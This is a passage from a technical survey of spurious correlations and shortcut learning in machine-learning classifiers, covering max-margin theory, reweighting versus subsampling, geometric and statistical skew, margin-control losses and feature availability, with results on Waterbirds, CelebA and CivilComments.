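This formula isn't in the paper, but it follows from the setup if one treats the noise vectors as exactly perpendicular. The sum is the squared hinge loss, a standard training loss, applied to the core and spurious features alone. So even in a model with a huge capacity to memorise, training sets the weights on these two features much as it would in a model with only two parameters. In this setting, the memorisation account is closely related to the argument about the best predictor. Noise in the core feature leaves larger shortfalls, and weight on the spurious feature reduces them for most examples.

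### The two bounds and the theorem

Sagawa and colleagues compared separators that ignore one of the two features. If the spurious feature has very little noise, a weight of about 1.3 on it is enough for every majority example. The same weight pushes every minority example to the wrong side, so the model has to memorise all $n_{\text{min}}$ of them. They show that some separator of this kind satisfies

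$$\|w\|^2 \le \gamma_1^2 + \gamma_2\,\frac{n_{\text{min}}}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2},$$

while every separator that ignores the spurious feature satisfies

$$\|w\|^2 \ge \gamma_3\,\frac{n}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2},$$

where the $\gamma$'s are positive constants. The bound for the core feature grows with the whole sample because a fixed fraction of all examples, $\Phi(-1/\sigma_{\text{core}})$, has a core value on the wrong side of zero. No core weight can fix those, and each needs a shift of at least 1. By that reasoning $\gamma_3$ is at least about 0.16 when $\sigma_{\text{core}} = 1$ and 0.31 when $\sigma_{\text{core}} = 2$. With a small enough minority, the separator that uses the spurious feature has the smaller norm.

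The actual minimum-norm separator can mix both features. The main theorem covers it under these conditions:

- the majority groups make up at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples, and there are at least 100 minority examples;
- $\sigma_{\text{core}}^2 \ge 1$ and $\sigma_{\text{spu}}^2 \le 1/(16\ln(100\,n_{\text{maj}}))$, where $n_{\text{maj}}$ is the number of majority examples;
- $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2 \le n_{\text{maj}}/600^2$, and $N$ is large enough.

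With high probability, the max-margin classifier then has a worst-group error of at least 2/3, which is worse than guessing. In the proof, the minimum-norm separator can be no longer than the one built from the spurious feature, so it can memorise at most one majority example in 200. With such a noisy core feature, that is possible only if the classifier separates the majority mainly through the spurious weight, which produces errors on the minority. The minority error given by the final inequality rises with core noise, from just under 70% at $\sigma_{\text{core}} = 1$ to about 93% at $\sigma_{\text{core}} = 2$.

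For comparison, removing the noise coordinates, so that the model can't memorise, and weighting the groups equally gives a worst-group error below 1/4. This assumes the same majority share, $\sigma_{\text{core}} = 1$, a noiseless spurious feature and unlimited data.

The theorem's conditions are extreme. Together they require at least 200,000 training examples and a spurious-core ratio of about 270 or more. Waterbirds is far smaller and has a much larger minority share. The theorem proves that the effect can happen, but experiments are needed to see how it behaves in milder conditions.

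### What the simulations show

The simulations used 3,000 examples with a majority share of 0.9. Each example had the 100 core coordinates with variance 100 described earlier and 100 spurious coordinates with variance 1, so the ratio of core to spurious variance was 100. Sagawa and colleagues passed the inputs through a fixed random matrix, set negative values to zero and trained logistic regression on the resulting "random features". They varied the model's size by changing the number of these features. They also divided each example's loss by its group's share of the training data so that all four groups counted equally.

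A small model that did not fit all the training data had the lowest worst-group error, 28.5%. For very large models, worst-group error levelled off at around 55%, even though their average error was lower. When the spurious coordinates were replaced with noise centred on zero, a large model had the lowest worst-group error, so the spurious feature had caused the large models' high worst-group error.

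The large models' minority error of 55% is about what training without group weights would have given. Averaging the coordinates gives $\sigma_{\text{core}} = 1$, as before, and $\sigma_{\text{spu}} = 0.1$. For these values, minimising the squared hinge loss gives a minority error of about 58%, and the Bayes-optimal rule with a noiseless spurious attribute gives 54%.

Large models did worse than small ones on the worst group only when the majority share and the ratio were both high enough. With groups of equal size, large models beat all the small ones. With a majority share of 0.9, small models did better only at ratios of about 1 or more. Raising the ratio hardly affected the small models, while raising the majority share hurt models of every size.

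These results are only indirect evidence about core noise, because Sagawa and colleagues changed the ratio of core to spurious variance by changing the spurious variance. They kept the core variance at 100 so that the best achievable worst-group error would stay the same. The ratio alone doesn't determine how much a model has to memorise. Standard deviations of 0.1 for the core feature and 0.01 for the spurious feature also give a ratio of 100, but with so little core noise, practically no examples fall on the wrong side.

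### Larger models on CelebA and Waterbirds

On CelebA, the same team trained ResNet10, a small image network, at widths from 1 to 96, again with reweighting. The narrowest network had a worst-group error of 12.4% in training and 25.6% on test images. Networks wide enough to fit the training set perfectly had worst-group test errors above 60%. On Waterbirds, they trained logistic regression on random features computed from the output of a fixed, pre-trained network. The lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, with 90 random features. Among models that fitted the training set perfectly, the lowest was 42.4%.

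The harm from size depends on the reweighting. With ERM, worst-group error was above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds at every model size. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, tested ERM on more architectures and found that larger models never did worse on the worst group. On Waterbirds, a pre-trained network with 152 layers had a worst-group error about 18% lower than one with 18 layers. Extra size neither helped nor hurt networks trained from scratch.

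Some evidence suggests that real networks memorise minority examples. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) identifies a small set of neurons that strongly affects training accuracy on minority examples but barely affects it on majority examples. This fits the idea of memorised exceptions, but it doesn't show that core noise caused them.

The experiments on model width don't isolate the effect of core noise either, because nobody varied it in these photographs. Ye and colleagues estimate that it is close to zero in Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that a model might instead rely on the spurious feature because the core feature, though accurate, is complex. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar failure when the core feature predicts the label perfectly but has a smaller scale than the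 spurious one.

### Why reweighting fails and subsampling works

Reweighting can fail even though it makes the 1% of blond men count as much as any other group. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, explain why for linear models. Giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times. The max-margin classifier depends only on where the points are, and extra copies don't move them. A model that has memorised one copy has memorised them all, so the extra weight requires no further memorisation.

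Subsampling changes the max-margin classifier by deleting examples at random until every group is the same size as the smallest one. In the example with 3,000 points, this leaves 600, half of them in the minority groups. A classifier that uses the spurious attribute still has to memorise 300 exceptions, but one that uses the core feature, with $\sigma = 1$, now has to memorise about 95 instead of 476.

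Subsampling leaves only 3.4% of the CelebA training set, yet it worked better than reweighting the full set. A large network trained on the subsample had an average error of 11.1% and a worst-group error of 15.1%. The best reweighted network, which was the narrowest one, had errors of 11.3% and 25.6%. Both had much higher average error than large networks trained by ERM on the full data, whose average error was as low as 4.6%.

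Subsampling may help for reasons besides reducing the number of exceptions. Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, point out that a larger sample from a Gaussian contains more extreme values. The majority groups therefore extend further towards the boundary than the minority groups, which tilts the max-margin classifier. Deleting majority examples restores the symmetry. For uniform noise, which has no tails, they find no benefit from subsampling. On this account, the benefit depends on the shape of the noise as well as its amount.

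Reweighting can also work with stronger regularisation or a different loss function. Strongly penalising large parameters improved the reweighted models of Sagawa and colleagues, but the models no longer fitted every training example. Wang and colleagues attribute reweighting's failure not to overparameterisation but to the usual loss functions, which decay exponentially as an example moves away from the boundary. They used a loss with a slower, polynomial decay, which makes the final classifier depend on the example weights. On a small subset of CelebA, reweighting with this loss raised test accuracy even in networks that fitted all the training data.

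Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis (2022), in *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized*, multiply the model's output by a different factor for each group inside the loss. In a Gaussian model with core and spurious features, they prove that this can make the worst-group error very small, no matter how rare the minority is. But the proof requires the core features to be at least as strong as the spurious ones relative to the noise, so it doesn't cover the case in which core noise is the problem.

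Reweighting also works when a model is too small to separate the data, although the weights may need to be larger than usual. *Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) derives the right weight for two Gaussian classes of unequal size and a squared loss. If the rare class makes up 20% of the data and there is one parameter for every five examples, the formula gives a weight of 7, instead of the 4 you would get from the class sizes alone. This result is for unequal classes rather than spurious correlations.

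### Small weights and reliance in regression

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) studies training without group weights and measures reliance more directly. In its model, the target is a linear function of the core features plus independent label noise. The spurious features are correlated with the core features but don't affect the target. To measure reliance, the paper combines the spurious features of one example with the core features of an unrelated one, like putting a truck in front of the background from a picture of a boat. It calculates the covariance $C$ between the model's output on this combination and the label of the example that supplied the spurious features (the boat). If the model ignores the spurious features, $C$ is zero.

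They prove that $C$ is zero on average over the label noise when there are more examples than features and no penalty on the weights. This agrees with the argument about the best predictor, because here the spurious features add no information once the core features are known. Ridge regression, which adds a penalty $\lambda\|\theta\|^2$ on the weights $\theta$, gives a different result. Suppose there is one core feature and one spurious feature, each with variance 1 and with a correlation of 0.9, and the target is the core feature plus noise. With unlimited data and $\lambda = 0.1$, the weights are about 0.73 on the core feature and 0.23 on the spurious one, because sharing the weight between correlated features reduces $\|\theta\|^2$.

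They also show that overparameterisation can act like such a penalty. A random-features model with far more features than training examples makes nearly the same predictions as ridge regression on the original inputs, even if its own penalty is zero. The effective penalty is then

$$\tilde\lambda = \frac{2d}{n}\cdot\frac{\tilde\mu^2}{\mu_1^2},$$

where $2d$ is the number of inputs and $\tilde\mu^2/\mu_1^2$ measures how non-linear the model's activation function is. In a simulation with 800 inputs and 2,000 examples, a common activation function gave an effective penalty of about 0.05 and clear reliance on the spurious features. A nearly linear one gave about 0.005 and almost no reliance. The number of random features doesn't appear in the formula, which fits the levelling off that Sagawa and colleagues saw in their largest models.

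This supports the idea that a bias towards small weights leads to reliance on spurious features, and extends it to ERM. The two papers only seem to disagree on regularisation. Strong penalties helped the reweighted models of Sagawa and colleagues by letting the group weights take effect, whereas with ERM they left worst-group error as bad as before or made it worse.

Bombari and Mondelli's regression results show that a model can rely on spurious features without any noise. The core features in their model are noise-free, so all the noise is in the labels, and the amount of label noise doesn't appear in their large-sample formula for $C$ at a given $\lambda$. Label noise can still increase the reliance indirectly. By their formula for test error, the best penalty is larger when the labels are noisier, and they prove that, with enough data, this penalty lies in the range where $C$ is still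 rising. A developer who tunes $\lambda$ on data with the same spurious correlation would therefore tend to get more reliance when the labels are noisier.

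## Why a perfectly reliable core feature is not enough

Removing the noise from a core feature stops the Bayes-optimal classifier from relying on a spurious one, because a core feature that determines the label leaves the spurious feature with no information to add. Ordinary training with ERM can produce classifiers that still rely on it, as Nagarajan and colleagues found even in tasks they designed so that there was no obvious reason for ERM to use the spurious feature.

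### Five constraints on the task

Every task had to meet five constraints, each of which rules out a different explanation for the failure.

1. The core feature determines the label, in training and in deployment. This rules out the argument about the best predictor.
2. The core feature has the same distribution everywhere. Otherwise the deployment examples might simply be harder. Suppose the true boundary is at $-0.5$, but every training example has a core value of $\pm 2$ or $\pm 3$. The max-margin classifier puts its boundary at 0 and gets a positive example at $-0.4$ wrong, with no spurious feature involved.
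3. Among examples with the same label, the core and spurious features are independent. Without this, the two could form a pattern that holds only in training. If they always add up to 1 in one class and $-1$ in the other, the max-margin classifier can end up using the sum.
4. The spurious feature is a single number that takes two values in training. This rules out cases where many weak spurious features add up to one that predicts every training label.
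5. The input gives the core and spurious features separately. If one coordinate held the core feature and another held the sum of the two, a classifier that used both coordinates would pick up the spurious feature along with the core one.

One task that fits these constraints uses the same two classes of handwritten digits as Colored MNIST, but without the flipped labels. Nagarajan and colleagues turned each image into 50,000 random features, enough for a linear classifier to separate the training data perfectly, and added one more feature to represent the background. This added feature always indicated the wrong class in the test data. The max-margin classifier's test accuracy was lower when the added feature had agreed more strongly with the label in training.

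In the simplest task of this kind, the core feature equals the label exactly, and the spurious feature is $+1$ or $-1$ and agrees with the label with probability $p$. The data then consist of four points at the corners of a square. The max-margin classifier depends only on where these points are, not on how often each occurs, so it ignores the spurious feature even if $p$ is 0.99. The digits must therefore have some property, absent from this task, that makes a classifier rely on the spurious feature.

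### Geometric skew

The explanation also depends on some digits being harder to classify than others. An example's margin is the model's output multiplied by the label, so it is positive when the prediction is right. To give every training example a margin of at least 1 using only the core features, the model's weight vector must have some minimum length. On the digits and on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, this minimum length increases as the training set grows. Nagarajan and colleagues take this growth as given. They suspect that larger samples contain rarer and harder examples, but they don't test this.

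Because the minority examples are a small sample, a short weight vector on the core features, of length $\|w_{\text{min}}\|$, is enough to classify them. Classifying the whole training set with the core features takes a longer vector, of length $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$, and the gap between the two lengths is the geometric skew. A classifier can instead use the spurious feature for the majority and the core features for the minority. If the spurious feature is $\pm 1$, this takes a length of roughly $\sqrt{1 + 4\|w_{\text{min}}\|^2}$, where the factor of 4 comes from doubling the core weights to cancel the spurious feature's push towards the wrong class and still reach the required margin. When the minority is small, this combined vector is shorter than $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$, so the max-margin classifier, which is the shortest one that meets the margin on every training example, uses the spurious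 feature.

With $r = \|w_{\text{min}}\| / \|w_{\text{all}}\|$, the paper states these bounds on the spurious weight:

$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{\text{spu}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1.$$

(The proof gives a stronger lower bound, close to $1 - 2r$ when $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$ is large.) As the minority shrinks, $r$ approaches 0 and the spurious weight must be at least close to 1. If the minority is as hard to fit as the whole training set, $r$ is 1 and the weight is zero. Flipping the spurious feature changes the output by $2w_{\text{spu}}$, so a weight of 1 can turn a margin of 1 into a margin of $-1$.

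Suppose there is one core feature, and its value always has the right sign. Its size is as small as 0.2 among the majority examples but happens to be at least 1 in the few minority training examples. A classifier that uses only the core feature needs a weight of 5, for a squared norm of 25. The max-margin classifier has a core weight of 1.67 and a spurious weight of 0.67, for a squared norm of about 3.2. It classifies every training example correctly, but it will misclassify any new minority example whose core value is smaller than 0.4 in size, even though the core feature still has the right sign.

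Nagarajan and colleagues found the same effect in survey data on obesity, using a linear classifier to predict a person's weight category from features such as height, weight and habits. In the original data, public transport use was almost unrelated to the category, and the classifier got every test example right. They then drew a training set in which public transport use agreed with the category for 581 people and disagreed for 10. The share of the classifier's weight vector on public transport rose about fifteenfold. Accuracy was 99.5% on test examples where transport use agreed with the category and 57.2% where it didn't.

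The spurious feature can also be hard to spot. Another experiment used pictures of cats and dogs tinted blue, except for about 20 that were tinted green regardless of the animal. A network trained on these pictures lost over 20 points of accuracy when every test picture was green. The tint doesn't predict the label, but the difference between the blue and green channels does, because it is a copy of the picture, with its sign reversed in the green ones. This difference therefore works as a feature for nearly all the training pictures but fails on the green ones.

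A positive spurious weight doesn't always do this much damage. Puli and colleagues point out that one can infer little about accuracy from the bounds, and they give an example of a linear classifier that puts some weight on the shortcut and still gets every test example right. Errors can also be rare in the case with one core feature. Suppose the sizes of the core values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with 2,700 majority and 300 minority examples. The smallest sizes will typically be about 1/2,701 and 1/301, which gives a spurious weight of about 0.8. But the core weight is then over 500, so the classifier errs only on minority examples whose core values are smaller than about 0.0015 in size, or about 0.15% of minority examples. The bounds are more worrying when many examples lie close to the margin, as is typical when a model has far more features than examples.

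### Statistical skew

The max-margin classifier describes where training ends up, and gradient descent can take a very long time to get there. In the four-point dataset, Nagarajan and colleagues solve for the weights at every moment of training. They use the exponential loss $e^{-yf}$, where $f$ is the model's output, which behaves much like the log loss and is easier to analyse. Starting from zero and taking very small steps, the weights at time $t$ satisfy

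$$w_{\text{core}} + w_{\text{spu}} = \ln(1 + 2pt), \qquad w_{\text{core}} - w_{\text{spu}} = \ln\big(1 + 2(1-p)t\big).$$

The first expression is the margin on majority examples and the second is the margin on minority examples. At the start of training, every example has the same loss and contributes a gradient of the same size. The spurious weight therefore grows at $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ times the rate of the core weight, which is how the classifier comes to rely on the spurious correlation. Later in training, the losses are tiny, so the gradients that might correct the balance between the two weights are tiny too.

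The spurious weight levels off at $\tfrac12\ln(p/(1-p))$, about 1.1 when $p = 0.9$, rather than shrinking, while the core weight keeps growing like $\ln t$. The ratio of spurious to core weight starts at 0.80 and falls to 0.26 at $t = 100$, 0.17 at $t = 1{,}000$ and 0.08 at $t = 1{,}000{,}000$. Eventually, halving the ratio requires squaring the training time. For every task that meets the five constraints and has no geometric skew, the ratio of the spurious to the core part of the output provably falls in proportion to $1/\ln t$, and it falls more slowly when the correlation is stronger.

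The spurious weight does not affect accuracy on the four-point dataset, because the core weight is always larger and every point is classified correctly. It can cause errors when the features change in size. At $t = 1{,}000$, a minority example would be misclassified if its core value fell below 17% of its training value, or if its spurious value were six times as large as in training.

Testing real networks for statistical skew requires removing geometric skew first. Nagarajan and colleagues built a control set by making two copies of each of 30,000 digit images, one with a spurious feature that agreed with the label and one with a spurious feature that disagreed. For the experimental set, they duplicated the examples that agreed until these outnumbered the rest 10 to 1. Duplicates leave the max-margin classifier unchanged, but a network trained on the experimental set still lost more accuracy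 when the spurious feature changed than one trained on the control set. The same thing happened on CIFAR-10 with coloured lines as the spurious feature. The CIFAR-10 network trained on the control set wasn't completely robust either, which Nagarajan and colleagues take as a sign that neural networks have further reasons to fail.

The two skews need different remedies. Oversampling the minority removes statistical skew but not geometric skew, for the same reason that reweighting fails in models that fit all their training data. One suggested remedy for geometric skew is to shrink the margins on minority examples during training, so that the minority becomes as hard to fit as the majority. A proof also shows that once both skews are gone, there is no reason for a linear classifier to rely on the spurious feature in these tasks.

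### Large margins and uniform margins

Puli and colleagues go further and show that a linear classifier can do worse than guessing on the minority although the core feature is perfect. In their model the label $y$ and the spurious attribute $a$ are the same as in the simplified Waterbirds model, and the input is

$$x = [\,B a,\; y,\; \delta\,], \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_{d-2}).$$

The core feature is the label itself. The spurious feature is $B$ times larger, which makes it easier to use, and the other $d - 2$ coordinates are noise. A linear classifier trained on 1,000 examples with $p = 0.9$, $B = 10$ and $d = 300$ got every training example right, but fewer than 40% of the test examples, which had $p = 0.1$. Test accuracy was about 90% on the majority group and 30% on the minority group.

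The explanation is again the length of the weight vector. Using only the core feature requires a squared norm of 1. A classifier can instead put a weight of about $1/B$ on the spurious feature and memorise the $k$ minority examples through the noise coordinates. If $d$ is much larger than $k$, this requires a squared norm of only about $4k/d + 1/B^2$. With 10 minority examples, 3,000 coordinates and $B = 10$, that is about 0.023.

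The theorem applies to the max-margin classifier when the training set is large, the minority is less than a tenth of it, and both $d$ and $B$ are large enough relative to the size of the minority. With high probability, the spurious feature then contributes more to the output than the core feature does, so accuracy on new minority examples is at most 50%. The result also holds with fewer weights than training examples, so overparameterisation is not required. The model only needs enough noise coordinates to memorise the minority, which is far fewer than it would need to memorise the whole training set.

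Puli and colleagues attribute reliance on the shortcut to the preference for large margins. Max-margin training requires every margin to reach 1 but lets some be much larger than others. A classifier can therefore use the shortcut, which increases its margins on the majority and reduces them on the minority. When there are more examples than weights, the noise coordinates can't make up this difference. Puli and colleagues prove that the only linear classifier with equal margins is then the one that uses the core feature alone.

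They propose four losses that push margins towards a common value, and call the approach margin control. Each one discourages margins from growing without limit:

- $\sigma$-damp multiplies the output by a factor that shrinks as the margin grows, before computing the log loss. The loss is lowest at a margin of $1.278T$, where $T$ is a setting. (The main text of the paper gives $0.278T$, which is the damped value at that point.)
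- $\sigma$-stitch follows the log loss up to a chosen margin and then turns back up.
- Marg-log adds a penalty of $\lambda\log(1 + f^2)$, where $f$ is the model's output.
- Spectral decoupling, which comes from earlier work, adds a penalty of $\lambda f^2$.

In the linear model, all four reach perfect or nearly perfect test accuracy. Puli and colleagues also tested them on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. CivilComments is a set of online comments labelled toxic or not, and its spurious feature is the mention of demographic groups. For comparison, they ran Just Train Twice and Correct-n-Contrast. Both methods train a model with ERM to guess which examples are in the minority, then train a second model using those guesses. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, averaged over two runs. In each cell, the first number comes from tuning the settings with group labels and the second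 from tuning without them.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.8 / 57.5 | 70.8 / 69.1 | 60.1 / 60.7 |
| Just Train Twice | 75.2 / 53.3 | 71.7 / 71.7 | 69.9 / 53.4 |
| Correct-n-Contrast | 81.1 / 67.8 | 68.0 / 60.0 | 68.8 / 61.4 |
| $\sigma$-damp | 79.4 / 70.8 | 78.6 / 74.8 | 69.6 / 65.6 |
| $\sigma$-stitch | 81.1 / 76.7 | 75.9 / 74.5 | 67.8 / 66.0 |
| Marg-log | 82.8 / 74.2 | 78.2 / 77.9 | 68.4 / 66.8 |
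| Spectral decoupling | 81.4 / 70.3 | 80.5 / 78.7 | 69.9 / 67.8 |

Margin control beat ERM on every dataset, and its advantage over the two-stage methods was clearest without group labels. But there were only two runs, and ERM's 72.8% on CelebA has a standard deviation of 9.4 points. CelebA is also a poor test of the claim about perfect core features, because it labels many blond people as not blond. Puli and colleagues found these people among the mistakes of a model trained on groups of equal size. Waterbirds is closer to the theory's setting because its labels are more accurate.

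ERM's results on CelebA also depended heavily on the learning rate (the size of each training step) and on weight decay, a penalty on large weights. ERM exceeded 60% with only two of the eight combinations. In the best run, a high learning rate seems to have stopped the margins from growing, and the loss was about the same in both groups. Puli and colleagues conclude that a high learning rate and strong weight decay may have a similar effect to margin control. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, found that high learning rates reduced reliance on spurious features across many datasets in which the core feature determines the label. They emphasise a different mechanism. At high learning rates, networks make confident mistakes on minority examples during training, and those mistakes seem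 to matter for the improvement.

### Core features that vary within a class

The guarantee for uniform margins depends on the core feature equaling the label exactly. Real core features vary within a class. Some ducks have broader bills than others, so no linear rule based on bill width gives them all the same margin.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, show what this variation does to linear networks. In their model the data form Gaussian clusters, large ones for the majority groups and small ones for the minority groups, and the clusters hardly overlap. If the cluster centres are perpendicular and at distance 1 from the origin, a network trained with the squared loss gives the direction of a cluster with share $\pi$ of the data a weight of size

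$$\frac{\pi}{v + \pi},$$

where $v$ is the average variance within clusters. With no variance, every cluster gets a weight of 1, whatever its size. With $v = 0.1$, a cluster with 45% of the data gets 0.82 and one with 5% gets 0.33. So the imbalance between the groups affects the final classifier only because examples within a group differ from each other.

Lim and colleagues also prove that, as the penalty in spectral decoupling gets stronger, the classifier approaches the one that squared loss gives. Strong margin control therefore doesn't remove this imbalance, and they conclude that the preference for large margins can't be the only cause of shortcut learning.

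Gaussian clusters always overlap a little, so the label in their model is only nearly determined. But the same effect appears when the core feature is never wrong. Suppose the core value always has the right sign, its size has mean 1 and variance $v$ and does not depend on the group, and the spurious attribute agrees with the label with probability $p$. Minimising the squared loss with unlimited data gives

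$$\frac{w_{\text{spu}}}{w_{\text{core}}} = \frac{c\,v}{1 - c^2}, \qquad c = 2p - 1.$$

When $v = 0$, as in the model of Puli and colleagues, the spurious weight is zero. If the sizes are instead spread evenly between 0.13 and 1.87, then $v = 0.25$, and with $p = 0.9$ the ratio of the spurious weight to the core weight is 0.56. The classifier then misclassifies the 24% of minority examples whose core value is smaller than 0.56. The max-margin classifier would make no mistakes here, because with unlimited data both groups contain core values down to 0.13 and there is no geometric skew. Margin control can help or hurt, depending on how much the core feature varies and how strong the penalty is.

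### Whether hard examples make a core feature unreliable

Noise in the core feature is enough to make a classifier rely on a spurious feature that carries extra information about the label, at least if the classifier comes close to the best predictor. These results show that such noise isn't necessary for reliance. One could object that the core feature in most of these tasks is perfectly reliable only in principle. An expert could identify a duck seen from behind at dusk from the bird alone, but a classifier that has seen only three such ducks in training may not be able to, which makes the bird an unreliable feature for that classifier.

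An example can add to the cost of memorisation even if its core value is on the right side of zero. With a core weight of 1 and no spurious weight, a hard example with a core value 0.1 on the right side adds 0.81 to the sum in the formula, and a noisy example with a core value 0.1 on the wrong side adds 1.21. In a finite training set, hard and noisy examples therefore have similar effects on the max-margin classifier, and the spurious feature reduces the amount each adds.

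In the example with core values spread evenly between 0 and 1, ten times as much training data in the same proportions would cut the share of misclassified minority examples from about 0.15% to 0.015%. But in the Gaussian model, more data would not lower the best rule's minority error, because the background there is evidence about the label. It therefore makes sense to reserve "unreliable" for features that leave the label uncertain even with unlimited data, and to treat hard examples as a separate, finite-sample problem.

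Even if noise were defined to include hard examples, it would not explain all the reliance on the spurious feature. In the four-point dataset, every core value is exactly $+1$ or $-1$ and no example is harder than any other, yet gradient descent puts weight on the spurious feature and takes an extremely long time to make that weight negligible.

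## Reliability against ease of learning

In the four-point dataset, the core and spurious features have the same size and occupy separate coordinates, so neither is easier to use. In photographs, one feature is often easier to use than the other. Water is a large patch of a few colours, while telling a duck from a partridge depends on finer detail in a smaller part of the picture. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call this ease of use availability and vary it separately from predictivity. Core noise lowers the core feature's predictivity, but a network may rely on a spurious feature mainly because it is more available.

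### Amplification and nesting

Their synthetic data start from two numbers per example, a shortcut feature $z_s$ and a core feature $z_c$. Given the label $y$, the features are normal with means $y\mu_s$ and $y\mu_c$, variance 1 and covariance $\sigma_{sc}$. This model keeps the noise constant and varies the class means, so the predictivity of a feature is $\Phi(\mu)$. A predictivity of 90% corresponds to $\mu \approx 1.28$, or $\sigma \approx 0.78$ in the simplified Waterbirds model.

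The network receives a mixture of the two in 100 dimensions:

$$x = \alpha_s w_s z_s + \alpha_c w_c z_c,$$

where $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions of length 1. Raising $\alpha_s$ amplifies the shortcut, which, like any rescaling, leaves its predictivity unchanged. In an image, a feature might be amplified in this sense because it covers more pixels or has more contrast.

The other way to change availability is nesting, which passes a feature through a random network with several nonlinear layers before adding it to the input. The input still contains the feature's information, but more layers make the function needed to recover it more complicated.

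### Reliance beyond the optimum

To measure reliance, Hermann and colleagues test a trained network on 900 points that pair 30 values of $z_s$ with 30 values of $z_c$. If $\hat{y}_i = \pm 1$ is the predicted class for point $i$, their score is equivalent to

$$\text{reliance} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\Big|\sum_i \hat{y}_i\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{s,i})\Big| - \Big|\sum_i \hat{y}_i\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{c,i})\Big|\right).$$

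The score is 1 for a classifier that uses only the shortcut, $-1$ for one that uses only the core feature and 0 when both have the same influence. The shortcut bias is the network's score minus the score of the optimal classifier.

The subtraction is necessary because the optimal classifier also uses the shortcut when the core feature is noisy. Suppose the shortcut has a predictivity of 85% and the covariance is 0.6, the value in the main experiments. The optimal score then works out to about $-0.97$ if the core feature has a predictivity of 95%, $-0.67$ at 90% and 0 at 85%. A network with a score of 0 therefore has a bias of 0.97 in the first case and no bias in the last, where the optimal classifier relies on the shortcut just as much. Without the subtraction, one would attribute an effect of core noise to availability.

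A positive bias means that the network uses the shortcut more than it should, though it may still rely more on the core feature. For example, with core predictivity at 90% and shortcut predictivity at 85%, the core feature has more influence even at a bias of 0.5.

### What the networks learned

In the main experiments, the core feature's predictivity was always 90%, and the shortcut's was never higher. Hermann and colleagues trained eight-layer networks on 3,200 examples and averaged the results of ten runs. When the two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they could rely more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive. The pattern was similar with covariances of 0.4 and 0.8.

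Deeper networks had a larger bias when the shortcut was 85% predictive and amplified 64 times relative to the core feature. Networks with nonlinear activation functions had a larger bias than linear ones when the two features were equally predictive and the amplification ratio was 32. A single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce a bias, while linear networks stayed fairly close to the optimum. As expected, the networks also favoured a shallowly nested shortcut over a more deeply nested core feature.

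The result for linear networks can be reconciled with the work of Puli and colleagues, whose linear classifier did worse than guessing on the minority because the spurious feature was ten times larger than the core feature. Their inputs also contained hundreds of noise coordinates, which the classifier could use to memorise the minority. The inputs here contain only the two features, both noisy, so a linear model can't fit every label. With enough training, it approaches the least-squares solution, where multiplying a feature by 64 divides its weight by 64 and leaves the predictions unchanged. Scale can therefore have a large effect on a linear model, but only when something favours short weight vectors.

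Hermann and colleagues also used images in which a circle and a square represented the two features, with each shape's colour showing its feature's value. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, and varied the circle's area. When both shapes were 90% predictive, the network's bias towards the circle grew as the circle got larger. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the bias persisted even when the circle was less predictive than the square.

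These experiments show that predictivity alone doesn't explain which features a network relies on. Core predictivity was 90% in all of them, so they don't show how reliance changes with core noise.

### Birds, faces and text

Hermann and colleagues found a similar result on Waterbirds. They kept the bird's predictivity at 99%, varied the background's, and trained ResNet-18 on 1,200 images. As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose on images where it matched the bird and fell on images where it didn't. The gap between the two accuracies grew much faster than it would for a Bayes-optimal classifier. They found the same pattern in CelebA with "attractive" as the label and smiling as the other feature.

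They attribute the excess to the background's availability and tested this by making the background less available. The network's reliance shifted towards the bird when they removed patches of the background, turned it grey, filtered out fine detail or added noise. Enlarging the bird had the same effect. Similar changes affected a network that had learned general image features from ImageNet, a large photo collection, and had only its last layer retrained.

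The comparison with the optimal classifier assumes that the bird identifies the class 99% of the time. That is true of the labels, but a network trained on 1,200 photographs probably can't learn to recognize birds that accurately. Some of its excess reliance on the background may therefore be sensible. Enlarging the bird is also ambiguous evidence, because a larger bird both takes up more of the picture and shows more detail. Changing only the background gives better evidence, since the bird stays as reliable as it was.

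Text classifiers have similar biases. Suppose a classifier is trained to tell code from prose, but all the code is in Spanish and all the prose is in English. Language and content predict the label equally well, so a difference in predictivity can't explain why the classifier relies on one over the other. After fine-tuning on such data, the small language model Qwen3-1.7B sorts passages by language, grouping Spanish prose with the code and English code with the prose. Across many pairs of text features, a single strength score for each feature predicts fairly well which one the fine-tuned model will follow. Language is among the strongest features, and the presence of false claims is among the weakest. Making the weaker feature more intense, for example by making every sentence false, mostly changes the outcome only when the two strengths are already close.

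### The kernel explanation

Hermann and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation for networks with one hidden layer. Training a very wide network approximates a form of kernel regression, which predicts from the similarity between examples. The similarity measure, called the neural tangent kernel (NTK), depends on the network's architecture. The kernel's eigenfunctions are patterns that the network learns independently of each other, and each pattern's eigenvalue determines how fast the network learns it.

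They ask how much the shape of the learned function changes when one feature becomes slightly more available. For a linear network, the kernel has only one eigenfunction with a nonzero eigenvalue, so a change in availability can stretch the function but can't change its shape. Neither feature therefore has an advantage.

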